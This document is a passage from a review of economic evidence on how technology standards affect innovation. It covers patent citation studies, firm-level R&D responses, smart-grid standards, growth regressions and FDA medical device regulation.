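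A standard that changes every week is harder to use in law or certification, because a regulator who cites it or an auditor who checks a company against it needs to know exactly what it required on a given date. The WHATWG keeps dated copies and publishes a fixed draft about every six months, partly so that companies know which text their patent commitments cover. An AI safety standard could work the same way, but its drafters would also have to decide how long each dated version remains valid, since a company that passed an audit in June might no longer comply in July.

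## Patent studies: what firms invent after a standard is published

Firms in electronics, telecommunications and manufacturing patent much of what they invent, so economists can count patents before and after a standard appears, for thousands of standards at once. Patent counts miss inventions that were never patented, including many improvements to the web. The studies' results conflict. In one study, firms close to a new standard raise their R&D spending. In another, firms file fewer patents after their countries adopt standards. In a third, patenting rises, but the increase is clear only in the fifth year. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which firms they compared.

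### Linking a patent to a standard

The most direct link between a patent and a standard is a firm's own statement that the patent is *standard-essential*, meaning that anyone following the standard must use it. For example, a phone maker cannot build an LTE phone without using techniques that Qualcomm, Nokia and others have patented. Many standards bodies ask members to disclose relevant patents while a committee is still drafting the standard, and to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

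These statements are only a rough guide. Some firms declare patents that turn out not to be essential, and others make a general promise to license without naming any patent. Rysman and Simcoe found in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations* that only a fifth to a third of disclosures at four large standards bodies listed a US patent.

Rysman and Simcoe cite an estimate that IBM spent $500 million on standards work in 2005, about 8.5% of its R&D budget. Firms also file patents around upcoming standards, so any count of patents near a standard includes some that exist mainly to earn royalties.

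The amount of such patenting depends on the licensing rules. Bonani found that a change in licensing policy at the IEEE, the engineers' organisation that writes the Wi-Fi standards, cut standard-related patenting by 40.4%. If that estimate is right, much of the patenting around those standards depended on what patent owners expected to earn from licences. The estimate does not measure how much useful invention was lost, since some of the missing patents may have covered small variations that only strengthened a firm's claim to royalties. Some firms may also have taken their work to other standards bodies.

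Researchers who do not want to rely on declarations can either compare the wording of patents and standards, or test whether firms patent more or less when their countries adopt a standard, without linking individual patents to it.

### Picking good technology, or making it matter

Technologies in standards tend to be important, for two possible reasons. A committee may pick inventions that would have mattered anyway, which Rysman and Simcoe call a selection effect. Or its choice may lead firms to use and build on an invention they would otherwise have ignored, which they call a marginal effect.

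Lawyers have argued over this distinction. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Rambus, a designer of memory chips, of gaining market power by hiding its patents from a standards body. Rambus replied that its technology was better and that the committee would have chosen it even if it had known about the patents.

Rysman and Simcoe tried to measure both effects with 724 US patents that firms had disclosed to the IEEE, the IETF, the American National Standards Institute or the International Telecommunication Union. They counted how often later patents cited each one, since a citation usually means that a later inventor worked on something related. Disclosed patents received about twice as many citations a year as ordinary patents from the same field and year. They also stayed relevant for longer, with the average citation coming 5.0 years after the patent's grant, compared with 4.2 years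 for ordinary patents.

This comparison cannot separate the two effects, so Rysman and Simcoe also compared each disclosed patent with itself before and after disclosure. Citations to any patent rise and then fall as it ages, but the researchers could allow for this because firms disclosed their patents at different ages. If a firm disclosed one patent three years after its grant and another seven years after, citations to the second patent between those ages show how often a patent that is good enough for a standard is cited before it is disclosed.

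Citations rose by 19% after disclosure in the basic comparison, and by 47% when the researchers excluded the two years before disclosure, when citations had already begun to climb. When they compared the effects of selection and disclosure, selection accounted for about 80% of the gap between disclosed and ordinary patents, and disclosure for 20%. On those figures, simply comparing standardised technologies with others would overstate the effect of standardising about fivefold.

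The 20% could itself be too high. Citations may have climbed early because committee members had started to work with a technology before its owner sent the formal letter, or because committees notice technologies just as they take off. In the second case, part of the later rise would have happened without a standard. Rysman and Simcoe found no upward trend between five and two years before disclosure, which is some evidence against a long build-up, but they are cautious about calling the effect causal.

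Citations are also an ambiguous sign of influence, because disclosure makes a patent better known and some later inventors cite a patent they are trying to get around. Publicity should not affect how often a firm cites its own patents. Those citations rose by a similar amount, but there was too little data to rule out chance. The researchers also could not tell which disclosures led to a published standard, and nearly all the patents covered computing and communications.

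### Firms whose patents resemble a new standard

*Patents that Match your Standards* (Bergeaud, Schmidt and Zago, 2023) linked patents to standards by their wording. Experts at a commercial database had tagged more than 0.6 million standards with keywords, and the researchers searched for those keywords in the abstracts of 21.5 million patents filed between 1980 and 2010. Rare keywords counted for more. The researchers found 1.6 billion pairs of patents and standards with at least one keyword in common and kept the 100 million closest.

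A patent and a standard can share words by accident, so the study tested whether the matches were meaningful. Patents that matched at least one standard were worth 4.7–8.1% more than others in the same field, judging by how the owner's share price moved when the patent office granted them. Other inventors cited them more often, and their owners were more likely to pay the fees that keep a patent in force.

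The researchers then scored several hundred or more listed American firms for every quarter from 1984 to 2010. A firm's score rose when a newly published standard resembled patents the firm already held. Only patents at least a year old counted, so a firm could not raise its score by filing shortly before a standard was published.

More inventive firms usually do better with or without a standard. To account for this, Bergeaud and colleagues compared firms in the same industry and quarter, and adjusted for each firm's usual sales and spending. The comparison then depends on the timing of the standard. A firm may know that its field will eventually get a standard, but it may not know when, or how closely the text will match its own patents.

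Judging by share prices, investors do not seem to have seen the standards coming. A draft usually becomes public four to eight months before the final standard. Firms with matching patents did no better than expected on the stock market before that window, then did better at about the time the draft came out. Professional analysts raised their profit forecasts at the same point.

This is good evidence that outsiders were surprised, but weaker evidence that the firms were, since some had engineers on the committees. The results held when the researchers accounted for membership of standards bodies, and when they counted only international standards, over which American firms have less influence. With standards from American bodies alone, the effects vanished or the firms were already on a different path before publication. So the method works less well where firms have the most influence over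 a standard's text.

In the first year after publication, firms with any matching patent increased their sales by 5.6% and their market share by 5.2%, compared with firms that had none. Almost half of the observations had a match, so the matched group includes more than a few leading firms. These firms' R&D spending rose by 4.7% on average. Bergeaud, Schmidt and Zago (2022), an earlier draft under the same title, also reported an 11.3% rise in capital investment.

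The R&D result depends on competition. In most industries, firms close to the standard raised R&D at once and kept it higher for about a year and a half. In the 25% of industries with the highest mark-ups over cost, they cut R&D from the sixth quarter onwards. Bergeaud and colleagues' explanation is that a firm in a close race has a reason to defend its new advantage, while a firm that was already far ahead has even less to fear from rivals than before.

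The 4.7% is a difference between firms, so we can't tell from it whether the industry as a whole spent more. Suppose two rivals each spend £100 million on R&D before the standard. The firm with matching patents would end up spending 4.7% more than its rival if it raised its own spending to £104.7 million, or if the rival cut back to £95.5 million. Total R&D would rise in the first case and fall in the second.

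To study whole industries, the researchers split each one into leaders, whose patents matched the new standards, and followers, whose patents did not. The table shows how many percentage points the standards published in an average quarter added to an industry's sales growth.

| | Whole industry | From leaders | From followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the first year | −0.03 | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| Over four years | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.09 |

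In the first year after a standard is published, the leaders gain roughly at the followers' expense, although the estimate of the followers' loss is too imprecise to be sure of. The followers later catch up. They start citing the leaders' patents after about a year, and from about the third year they account for a growing share of the industry's R&D and new patents. This supports the view that publishing a standard spreads knowledge that would otherwise have remained an advantage for its owners.

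The four-year gain of 0.11 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.21. The gain from one quarter's standards is small, but new standards are published all the time. If every quarter brought an average batch and the gains simply added up, the industry would eventually grow about 0.11 points faster each quarter, or about a fifteenth of its average quarterly growth of 1.64%. These figures measure growth in sales, which can come from copying as well as from invention.

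### Smart grids: fewer patents, more newcomers

The evidence from smart grids is less favourable. *Do Technology Standards Induce Innovation in Environmental Technologies When Coordination is Important?* (Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp, 2023) covered 2,751 firms in 19 countries from 2000 to 2016, and found fewer patents but more first-time inventors after standards were published. All the standards concerned interoperability, such as how a smart meter sends its data.

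Most of these standards began at international bodies, and national bodies adopted them later and at different times. Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp used these differences in timing, treating a firm that had patented mainly in Germany before 2000 as more exposed to German adoptions than one that had patented mainly in Canada. No single firm is likely to control when all its markets adopt a standard, so reverse causation is less of a worry here than in most studies.

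Each additional adopted standard was associated with 7.3% fewer smart-grid patents two years later. The 597 large firms, defined as those with more than 100 patents in related fields, filed 21.2% fewer, while the 2,154 small firms showed no change.

Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp suggest two explanations for the fall. A standard may discourage large firms from trying alternatives that would be hard to sell once the industry has settled on a convention. Or it may only confirm a convention the industry had already adopted, in which case patenting would have fallen anyway because the best ideas were used up. They cannot distinguish the two explanations with their data, and only the first would mean that the standard reduced invention.

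Firms without any smart-grid patent, by contrast, were more likely to file their first after standards appeared in their markets. The paper suggests this is because a published standard gives outsiders technical knowledge that only insiders had before. However, the sample includes only firms that obtained a smart-grid patent at some point, so standards may have led firms to enter sooner rather than attracted firms that would otherwise have stayed away.

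Another weakness is that the researchers had to guess where most of the firms sold their products. Of the 2,751 firms, 1,755 had no relevant patents before 2000, so the researchers assumed that these firms sold in the same countries as others from their home country. The result held under other assumptions.

The study's other weakness is that it measures only what happens when a country formally adopts a standard, which may have been public for some time. Engineers everywhere can read an international standard once it is published, but the study removes any effect that reaches all countries in the same year. If a standard helps inventors mostly when it first appears, the study would miss that help.

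#### Did early standards do better?

Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp also estimated separate effects for standards before and after a cut-off year to see whether timing mattered. They tried five cut-off years because there is no obvious year when smart grids became a mature technology. The table converts their estimates into the percentage change in patents associated with one more standard.

| Cut-off year | Before the cut-off | Plausible range (95%) | From the cut-off on |
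|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | +6% | −5% to +17% | −9% |
| 2009 | +13% | +3% to +24% | −10% |
| 2010 | +9% | +1% to +18% | −11% |
| 2011 | 0% | −9% to +10% | −9% |
| 2012 | −5% | −14% to +4% | −8% |

The result for late standards hardly depends on the cut-off year. Early standards raised patenting by roughly a tenth with a cut-off of 2009 or 2010, but the gain disappears with a cut-off of 2011.

The early gain may still be real. If standards stopped helping in about 2010, each later cut-off would mix more bad years into the early group, and the estimate would fall as it does here. But with data on only one technology, we cannot tell whether early standards did better because the technology was young or because something else changed around 2010.

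Policy and the rate of patenting also changed over this period. A 2007 US law required a federal agency to develop smart-grid standards, and the European Commission gave its standards bodies similar instructions in 2009 and 2011. According to the European Patent Office's *Surge in inventions for electricity grids*, international filings on grid technology grew by 30% a year around 2009 to 2013 and have stayed high since. Patenting by the firms in Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp's sample peaked in 2011. With patents growing that fast, the technology was hardly mature in 2010, so "early" and "late" may be poor names for the two periods.

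Contreras (2012) argued in *Standards, Patents, & Smart Grid* that lock-in would be nearly impossible to avoid, and patent holders would gain even more leverage, because US law called for smart-grid standards and regulators might write them into their rules. The International Electrotechnical Commission wrote many of these standards, and Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp found no declarations of essential patents for them, so competition for royalties probably does not explain their results. Patent holders do not always declare their patents, however.

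Their published article, Grégoire-Zawilski and Popp (2024), keeps the main findings and adds suggestive evidence that standards improved the quality of inventions. If so, part of the fall in patents may come from firms dropping weak ideas. A 21% fall would do little harm if the missing patents were mostly attempts to guess which convention would win, since a standard makes those guesses unnecessary.

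### Standards that the data did not predict

Agnoli and Bonev (2019), in *The effect of standardization on innovation*, tried to deal with another problem, that firms may change their research in anticipation of a standard. Their example is a firm deciding whether to prepare for a possible standard on the ethical use of AI in industry, perhaps by hiring researchers with the right training. If no standard appears, the firm loses the money it spent preparing.

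Some invented numbers illustrate the model. A firm has a research budget of 1 and can spend 0.1 of it on preparing for a standard. Research returns 60% if the standard arrives and the firm has prepared, nothing if the standard arrives and the firm has not prepared, and 30% if no standard arrives. With a discount rate of 5%, preparing pays only if the firm thinks the chance of a standard is above about 41%. Until then, the firm carries on as if there would be no standard, so its patents from that period show what it would have done without one.

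Agnoli and Bonev therefore looked for unexpected standards. Their data covered 253 technologies in 27 countries from 1995 to 2015, with a new standard in about 9% of cases. They trained a neural network to predict new standards from trade, income, research spending and earlier patents, and it predicted 58% of them a year ahead. For the standards it missed, they used a second program to forecast from earlier data how many patents inventors would have filed without the standard, then compared the forecast with the actual number.

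Patenting was higher than forecast after unpredicted standards, but the difference was statistically clear only in the fifth year, when there were between 113 and 158 extra applications, depending on how unlikely a standard had to be to count as a surprise. The average for a technology in one country was about 8,000 applications a year, so the gain was probably around 2% or less. Later patents did not cite the new ones any more than usual, so the standards seem to have led to more inventions of about the same quality. The gain was in rich countries, while the estimates for poorer countries were mostly negative.

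A simple before-and-after comparison of the same data gives the opposite result, that standards hold invention back. By the fifth year, filings had risen by 678 above their earlier average in cases with a new standard and by 1,181 in cases without one. The comparison would be biased in this direction if committees tend to write standards after a technology's fastest growth is over.

The study's weak point is its assumption that the standards came as a surprise. A neural network given a country's trade and income data can fail to predict a standard that every engineer in the industry has been discussing for three years. If firms had prepared for the standard, their earlier patents already reflect it, and the forecast does not fairly represent a world without it. Agnoli and Bonev acknowledge that they cannot test this assumption. They could also use only standards with declared essential patents,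 because they needed the declarations to link standards to patents. And because they tested five years, the probability that at least one would look significant by chance is higher than the usual 5%, though the effect does tend to grow towards the end of the period.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Standards | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rysman and Simcoe | Mostly computing and communications | The same patent before and after disclosure | Citations up 19–47% |
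| Bergeaud and colleagues | All kinds | Firms with and without matching patents | R&D up 4.7% in the first year |
| Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp | Smart-grid interoperability | Firms whose markets adopted more or fewer standards | Patents down 7.3% per standard |
| Agnoli and Bonev | New standards with declared essential patents | A technology and its forecast without a standard | Patents up in the fifth year, citations unchanged |

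Some of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. A firm can spend more on R&D and file fewer patents if it moves engineers from searching for alternatives to building products that follow the standard. Citations can rise while patents fall if firms make fewer inventions but concentrate them on the technology that the committee chose.

Timing may explain more of the difference in results. Bergeaud and colleagues used the earliest publication date of each standard. Agnoli and Bonev counted only newly developed standards and deliberately excluded later adoptions by other countries, which are most of what Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp measured. The two studies that start from a standard's first appearance find gains, and the one that starts from national adoption finds losses. This fits the idea that a standard's information helps inventors most when it is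 new, while formal adoption mainly shows that the debate is settled. That is only a guess, because the studies also differ in nearly every other way.

The time allowed for firms to respond to a standard also matters. In the industries Bergeaud and colleagues studied, followers took more than two years to increase their share of new patents, and the gain Agnoli and Bonev found was clear only after five. Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp looked two years ahead, which is long enough to see large firms cut back but perhaps too short to see others catch up, though their results held with different delays.

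The effect on patenting also differs between firms. Large smart-grid firms patented less while newcomers entered. For internet standards, Wen and colleagues found that patenting fell among outside firms, especially small ones, when commercial firms had written the standards and often owned related patents. These results suggest that newcomers gain from a standard when they can use it freely, and gain less or lose when they need licences from the firms that wrote it. None of these studies tests this directly by comparing similar standards with and without essential patents.

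These studies provide very little evidence about safety standards. Bergeaud and colleagues included them among their 0.6 million documents but did not report results for them separately, so their average combines rules for fire doors with rules for data formats. The other studies mainly concern compatibility. Patent counts would also miss most improvements in safety procedures, such as better ways to test a product or investigate an accident, so they would not show whether a standard had stopped companies from looking for such improvements.

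## Firm surveys and national growth estimates

Patent counts miss firms that improve their products without patenting anything, and they don't show how standards affect a whole economy. Broader evidence comes from statistical offices, which survey thousands of firms about innovation, and from economists, who compare national productivity with the number of standards in force. Both kinds of evidence measure standards crudely, because surveyed firms rarely have to name the standards they mean, and a national count gives a standard for screw threads the same weight as one for mobile telephone systems.

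### Stable and uncertain markets

Statistical offices across Europe run the Community Innovation Survey, in which firms report their innovation efforts, results and sources of ideas. Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, used the German edition to study innovation efficiency. *Measuring Innovation Efficiency Using Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (He) describes this as how well firms turn the resources they put into innovation into results. If two firms each earn £5 million from new products, but one spent £1 million developing them and the other £2 million, the first is twice as efficient, although comparing their earnings from new products alone would rank them equal.

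Blind and colleagues found that the effect of standards and of regulation depends on how uncertain the market is.

| | Formal standards | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Low market uncertainty | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| High market uncertainty | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

They argue from *information asymmetry*, where one side knows more than the other, and *regulatory capture*, where an industry bends the rules to suit itself. These ideas could explain the pattern. When technology and demand are hard to predict, officials know far less than firms, so their rules are likely to push money in the wrong direction, while a standard written by firms can draw on those firms' knowledge. In a stable market, officials can learn enough to write a sensible rule, and established firms can see which wording in a standard would raise their rivals' costs.

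Researchers often measure uncertainty by asking firms about it. In the Luxembourg survey of 2010, for example, firms rated how difficult it was to predict technological developments in their main market. In *Technological Uncertainty and Standardization Strategies*, Riillo, Allamano-Kessler and colleagues classed a firm as facing uncertainty if it answered high or medium-high. This measures uncertainty as managers perceive it, so two firms in the same industry can answer differently.

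Riillo and colleagues found that firms reporting more uncertainty were more likely to work on standards, either on their own or with a standards body. This complicates the German result, because if the firms that turn to standards in uncertain markets are the ones best able to use them, they will look efficient for reasons that have little to do with the standards.

The German finding is also easy to misread as evidence about whether to standardise early or late. Blind's review for ISO restates the low-uncertainty result as one about "mature markets", but an old product can face unpredictable demand, and a young technology can have a few large customers with steady orders. The result suggests that uncertainty alone is no reason to avoid a standard, but it does not show what happens when a committee picks one technology before anyone has tried the others.

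### Standards as insurance against failed research

A standard can also change the kind of innovation a firm attempts. In *The Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*, Foucart and Li model a standard as insurance for a firm that tries to develop a radically new product. If the attempt fails, the firm can still innovate incrementally by using a published standard to bring its products up to the level of the industry's best.

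Suppose a firm earns £5 million a year. It can pay £2 million to work from a standard, which guarantees earnings of at least £10 million. It can also try to develop a new product that would raise its earnings to £15 million. The cost of development rises faster than the chance of success. A 25% chance costs £0.625 million, and a 50% chance costs £2.5 million.

Without the standard, success is worth £10 million more than failure, and the firm does best by paying for a 50% chance of success, which gives an expected profit of £7.5 million. With the standard, success is worth only £5 million more than failure, and the firm does best with a 25% chance, which gives an expected profit of about £8.6 million. The firm therefore uses the standard, which halves its chance of a radical innovation.

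The example also shows a weakness of efficiency as a measure, since the standard makes the firm both more profitable and less inventive.

In this model, standards users would produce fewer radical innovations for two other reasons. The firms that are best at research have the least use for the insurance a standard offers. A firm may also turn to the standard only after learning halfway through that its research is going badly, in which case the standard did not cause the failure.

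Foucart and Li tested the model on 1,143 British manufacturers, using three rounds of the UK Innovation Survey covering 2006 to 2012. Firms rated how important information from technical, industry or service standards was to their innovation, and those that answered medium or high counted as users of standards. Foucart and Li measured incremental innovation as the share of sales from products new to the firm but not to its market, and radical innovation as the share from products new to the market. They compared each firm's use of standards in one survey with its sales in the next, adjusting for R&D, size, age, patents, research partners and industry.

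Firms that used standards had higher sales from incremental innovations and lower sales from radical ones. The table converts these estimates into shares of sales for a firm that is otherwise average for the sample.

| Share of sales from | Without standards | With standards | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products new to the firm only | 3% | 3.7% | 3.0% to 4.5% |
| Products new to the market | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.0% |

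The loss of radical innovation is statistically significant, but the gain in incremental innovation could be due to chance. On these figures, sales of all new products fall from 5% to 4.2% of total sales. The incremental gain came mostly from firms with low or medium R&D spending, while the loss in sales of radical innovations was greatest among the heaviest spenders, as the model predicts.

The negative result depends on the adjustments. In the raw data, firms that valued standards more highly sold more of both kinds of new product. They also had more research partners, and firms with more partners innovate more. Adjusting for such differences is reasonable, but a result that changes sign after adjustment deserves less confidence than one that doesn't. When Foucart and Li analysed the three survey rounds separately, two gave broadly similar results, but the 2011 round showed no clear link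 between standards and either kind of innovation.

Foucart and Li do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also could not tell which standards the firms had in mind, which could have been for plugs, test methods or safety. The firms rated standards as a source of information, so we can learn little from their answers about firms that follow a standard only because a law or a customer requires it. Estimates of how many firms use standards also vary widely between surveys. According to Blind, about half of the companies in one British survey used standards as a source of information for innovation, compared with just over 10% of innovative firms in a German one.

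### Counting standards as an input to growth

Growth studies use national statistics to estimate the effect of standards. They start from the usual account of growth, in which a country produces more because it has more workers, more capital (such as machines and buildings) or better ways of using them. They then add the country's stock of standards, which is the number published minus the number withdrawn.

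Vennerød, Skyum and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Benefits of Standardisation*, applied this method to Denmark, Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden from 1970 to 2019. Their main estimate is:

log(output per worker) = 0.32 × log(capital per worker) + 0.09 × log(stock of patents) + 0.06 × log(stock of standards) − 0.04 in a recession + a term for each country + a term for each year

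The 0.06 means that a country with 1% more standards has about 0.06% higher output per worker, other things equal. The stock of standards grew by about 7% a year over the period, so the researchers link standards to a little over 0.4 percentage points of yearly productivity growth (0.06 × 7), about a quarter of the total. Over the last decade the stock grew by only 1.7% a year, and the same calculation gives 0.1 points.

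Earlier studies used similar methods, and Vennerød and colleagues collected their results.

| Countries | Period | Effect of 1% more standards on output or output per worker | Share of growth in output per worker linked to standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1961–2006 | 0.18% | Not given |
| France | 1950–2007 | 0.12% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 1921–2013 | 0.11% | 37% |
| Nordic countries | 1976–2014 | 0.10% | 39% |
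| Canada | 1981–2019 | 0.05% | 38% |
| Nordic countries and the Netherlands | 1970–2019 | 0.06% | 25% |

Another study of 11 European countries produced estimates from 0.02% to 0.15%. The shares in the last column depend on the estimated effect and on how fast standards and productivity grew. This is why Canada has a larger share than France even though Canada's estimated effect is less than half of France's.

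### Why growth estimates cannot show cause

The number of standards and productivity have both risen for fifty years, but unrelated series can also rise together. Economists therefore test whether two series have a stable relationship over the long run. Vennerød and colleagues ran five such tests. Two supported a long-run link at the usual 5% significance level, two only at the looser 10% level, and one did not support it.

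The estimate also depends on how researchers allow for other influences on productivity over time. Older studies assumed that these influences change productivity by the same amount each year. Vennerød and colleagues estimated 0.10 under this assumption and 0.06 when they let the amount vary from year to year. When they compared the growth in standards in one year with the growth in productivity in the next, they estimated 0.04, though this version leaves out any slower effects. They prefer the 0.06 estimate. The method behind it is better than the older one, but it still can't account for an influence that affects some of the six countries more than others.

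European integration may be such an influence. From the late 1980s, European rules obliged these countries to adopt every European standard and withdraw conflicting national ones, and their catalogues grew quickly. The same reforms removed other barriers to trade, which could have raised productivity even if the new standards had no effect. If a country gained more from trade than its neighbours while its catalogue was growing fastest, the estimates would overstate how much standards raised productivity.

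Higher productivity can also lead to more standards, because richer and more inventive countries write more of them. Vennerød and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove which way the effect runs, but think standards probably affect productivity more than productivity affects standards. They rely partly on a test of whether past changes in one help to predict the other. This test can mislead when people act on expectations. For example, a committee may write a standard because its members expect a technology to spread, and the standard could then predict productivity growth without causing it.

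The biggest weakness of these estimates is that they rely on a count of standards. Taken literally, an effect of 0.06 means that a country could raise its productivity by about 4% by doubling its catalogue with texts copied from abroad, and that withdrawing obsolete standards would make it poorer. Revising a standard leaves the count unchanged, even if the new text is much better. The count makes more sense as a rough sign of how much modern technology a country has taken up, as Blind and Grupp thought. But in that case the estimates mostly measure the effect of technology on growth, and only partly the effect of the standards.

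Standards bodies have an interest in these results. The six national bodies commissioned the 2023 study, and standards bodies also published the French, British and Canadian ones. This does not make the figures wrong. The same consultancy, Menon Economics, had estimated 0.10 for the Nordic countries in 2018, and it later gave its clients a lower figure because it used a better method. But the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because most use the same model and a standards body has little reason to publish a study that found no effect.

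Vennerød and colleagues also compared 25 industries. A 1% larger stock of standards in an industry went with 0.06% higher output per worker, and a 1% larger stock among its suppliers went with 0.09%. A furniture maker, for instance, can change fabric suppliers more easily if they all use the same test for colour fastness. If this is right, firm surveys miss much of the benefit of standards, because they link a firm's own use of standards to its own results. The researchers conclude that industry probably produces too few standards, since firms do not earn the gains their customers make. But the industry comparison has the same problems establishing causation as the national one.

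### A dip in productivity, then a rise

Baron and Schmidt (2019), in *Technological Standardization, Endogenous Productivity and Transitory Dynamics*, used the dates of standards instead of their number. They reasoned that a new standard in information and communication technology marks when a whole industry can start using a set of inventions. In mobile telephony, for example, the number of new specifications rose in three waves, for 2G, 3G and 4G, each at about the time phones of that generation began to spread.

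Their data covered about 17,700 such standards that US bodies released between 1975 and 2011. They built a statistical model that predicts each quarter's output, investment, productivity and number of new standards from the previous three years of all four. When more standards came out than the model predicted, they treated the surplus as a signal of new technology and tracked what happened next.

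Productivity, meaning output beyond what the amounts of labour and capital can explain, fell for several quarters after the signal and then rose above its earlier path. Output and investment hardly moved at first, picked up after about a year and a half, and peaked after four to six years. After four years, investment in computers had risen about five times as much as investment in equipment overall, which suggests that the signal reflected computing technology and not a general boom. Share prices rose at once, so investors seem to have expected the later gains.

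Baron and Schmidt attribute the dip to the cost of replacing old systems with incompatible new ones. To check this, they separated first editions of standards from revisions. First editions led to a clear dip followed by a large gain, while the response to revisions was weaker. First editions also accounted for 30% of the long swings in output, and revisions for 5%. This fits the history of mobile telephony, where the industry extended each generation through releases and paid for new networks only when it moved to the next.

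The figures for long swings are the least reliable, because these swings last between 8 and 50 years and the data cover only 37. For ordinary business cycles, the signal explains 6–8% of the fluctuations in output, investment and productivity. Baron and Schmidt also mark some responses as clear when a 68% range around the estimate excludes zero, a looser test than the usual 95% range. Qualcomm, which earns royalties on patents in mobile standards, funded research at the university centre where Baron worked.

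The study shows when new technology starts to raise productivity, but it cannot show how much of the gain comes from the standard. The rise in productivity after LTE, for example, includes the effect of everything LTE can do, and nobody knows how much of that rise would have happened if phone companies had used several rival systems. Rysman and Simcoe's work on patents suggests that most of the importance of a standardised technology comes from its quality, and a smaller part from the committee's decision to choose it.

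Because of this timing, a researcher who looked only one year after a standard appeared could conclude that it had reduced productivity. Vennerød and colleagues found a small gain in the following year, which seems to conflict with the dip. The results may differ because the studies counted different things. In the six European countries, many additions to the national catalogue were texts that other countries had already begun to use, so firms there may have adopted the technology after others had solved its early problems. Baron and Schmidt also studied only information technology, where new systems often cannot work with old ones. A new standard for testing the colour fastness of cloth, for example, would be unlikely to cause such a dip.

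### National and international standards

The growth studies count all the standards in force in a country, whether or not other countries share them. A standard that only one country uses may still help firms there work together, but an inventor who wants to sell abroad has to adapt the product again for each market. An international standard gives the inventor a larger market without that extra work.

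Blind and Münch (2024), in *The interplay between innovation, standards and regulation in a globalising economy*, tested this idea on 26 high-income countries, using data at five-year intervals from 1998 to 2018. They compared the stocks of national and international standards with R&D spending and with international patent applications filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty.

Countries whose stock of international standards grew faster also raised their R&D spending more. The median increase in the stock over the period, 31%, was associated with R&D spending 0.03% of GDP higher, against average spending of 1.9% of GDP. National standards had no clear link with R&D. A 1% larger stock of international standards was associated with 0.35% more patent applications, and a 1% larger stock of national standards with 0.41% fewer.

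Blind and Münch calculate that median growth in international standards is linked to 145 more patent applications, and median growth in national standards to 119 fewer. Because these effects nearly cancel out, studies that count all standards together may find little overall effect on patents even if both are real.

The patent results are fragile. Leaving out either Finland or Japan makes the link with national standards statistically unclear, and leaving out the United States weakens the link with international standards. Each link also disappears unless the calculation includes both kinds of standard. This can happen with a real effect, when two influences grow together and work against each other, but it can also happen by chance with only 100 observations.

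The links also weaken over time. When Blind and Münch compared standards with outcomes five years later, they no longer found a clear link with R&D, and the link between international standards and patents was half as large. In their summary of the wider literature, Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam describe the effect of international standards on R&D and patents as "sustained positive", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

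A more basic problem is how Blind and Münch classified European standards. They counted them as national for EU members, which must adopt them, but as international for everyone else. A European standard for child car seats would therefore be national in Germany and international in Japan, although it gives a German manufacturer access to more than two dozen markets. Most of the 26 countries belonged to the EU for at least part of the period. For these countries, the study mainly compares European standards with worldwide ones, and it does not show what happens when a country writes rules that no other country shares.

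## Safety and quality standards: evidence from regulated products and workplaces

Safety and quality standards have no network effects that reward adoption, so findings about phone networks and data formats only partly apply to them.

Much of the harm from an unsafe product falls on people who did not buy it. A faulty gas heater can burn down the flat next door, and neither its maker nor its buyer fully takes that risk into account. Even buyers who care about safety often cannot tell how safe a product is. If a heater sells for £100, including £5 for a good shut-off valve, a rival that leaves out the valve can charge £95, and a shopper comparing the two boxes will probably take the cheaper one.

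Somebody has to enforce safety standards because a heater maker, for example, may gain customers by ignoring them, whereas a phone maker that departs from the common standard loses customers. The enforcer is usually a regulator or a large customer that writes the standard into its contracts.

Enforcement can also keep an old practice in place until the regulator changes the rule, even when every customer wants to replace it.

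### Medical devices and the cost of going first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk (Stern 2022, *The Regulation of Medical AI*). Low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, typically need no advance review. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices, such as implants that keep a patient alive, need full approval, which typically requires clinical studies.

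*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first high-risk medical device in a new category with later ones. The first spent 34% longer in approval, a delay of 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months against 21. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The underlying data cover 30 years and include coronary stents and silicone breast implants, according to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business. The delay takes up 16–21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, which implies a period of roughly three to four years.

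Small firms are less likely to go first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, where the first firm had an advantage. Drugs are chemicals that can go through broadly similar trials, while devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and a trial designed for one gives the FDA little guidance on how to test another. Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. Delays arose mostly because the firm did not know which data to collect and the FDA did not know how to judge them.

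Published guidance reduced this uncertainty. After the FDA set out what an application should contain and how it would assess it, approval times for later devices fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. This is some of the best evidence that writing down a safety requirement can speed up innovation, but it covers only nine kinds of device. The FDA probably writes guidance once it understands a device, so approvals might have become faster anyway. Firms may also have designed their devices to fit the tests in the guidance, but the study measured how quickly devices reached patients, which would not show this.

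Guidance also usually comes too late for the pioneer, because the FDA learns what to ask for from the pioneer's application. Competitors then benefit from that knowledge without having to produce it. Stern suggests that a firm and the FDA could start working on evaluation methods early in a device's development, before the firm applies.

Lighter rules can also help innovation. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied cases where the FDA eased its requirements for some established types of medical device but not for others. The affected types had more and better new technologies, more new firms and lower prices for procedures that used them. The gains in new technology were largest among smaller firms and those with little experience of regulation. Because these types were already established, the result gives little guidance on how strictly to regulate a new type of device.

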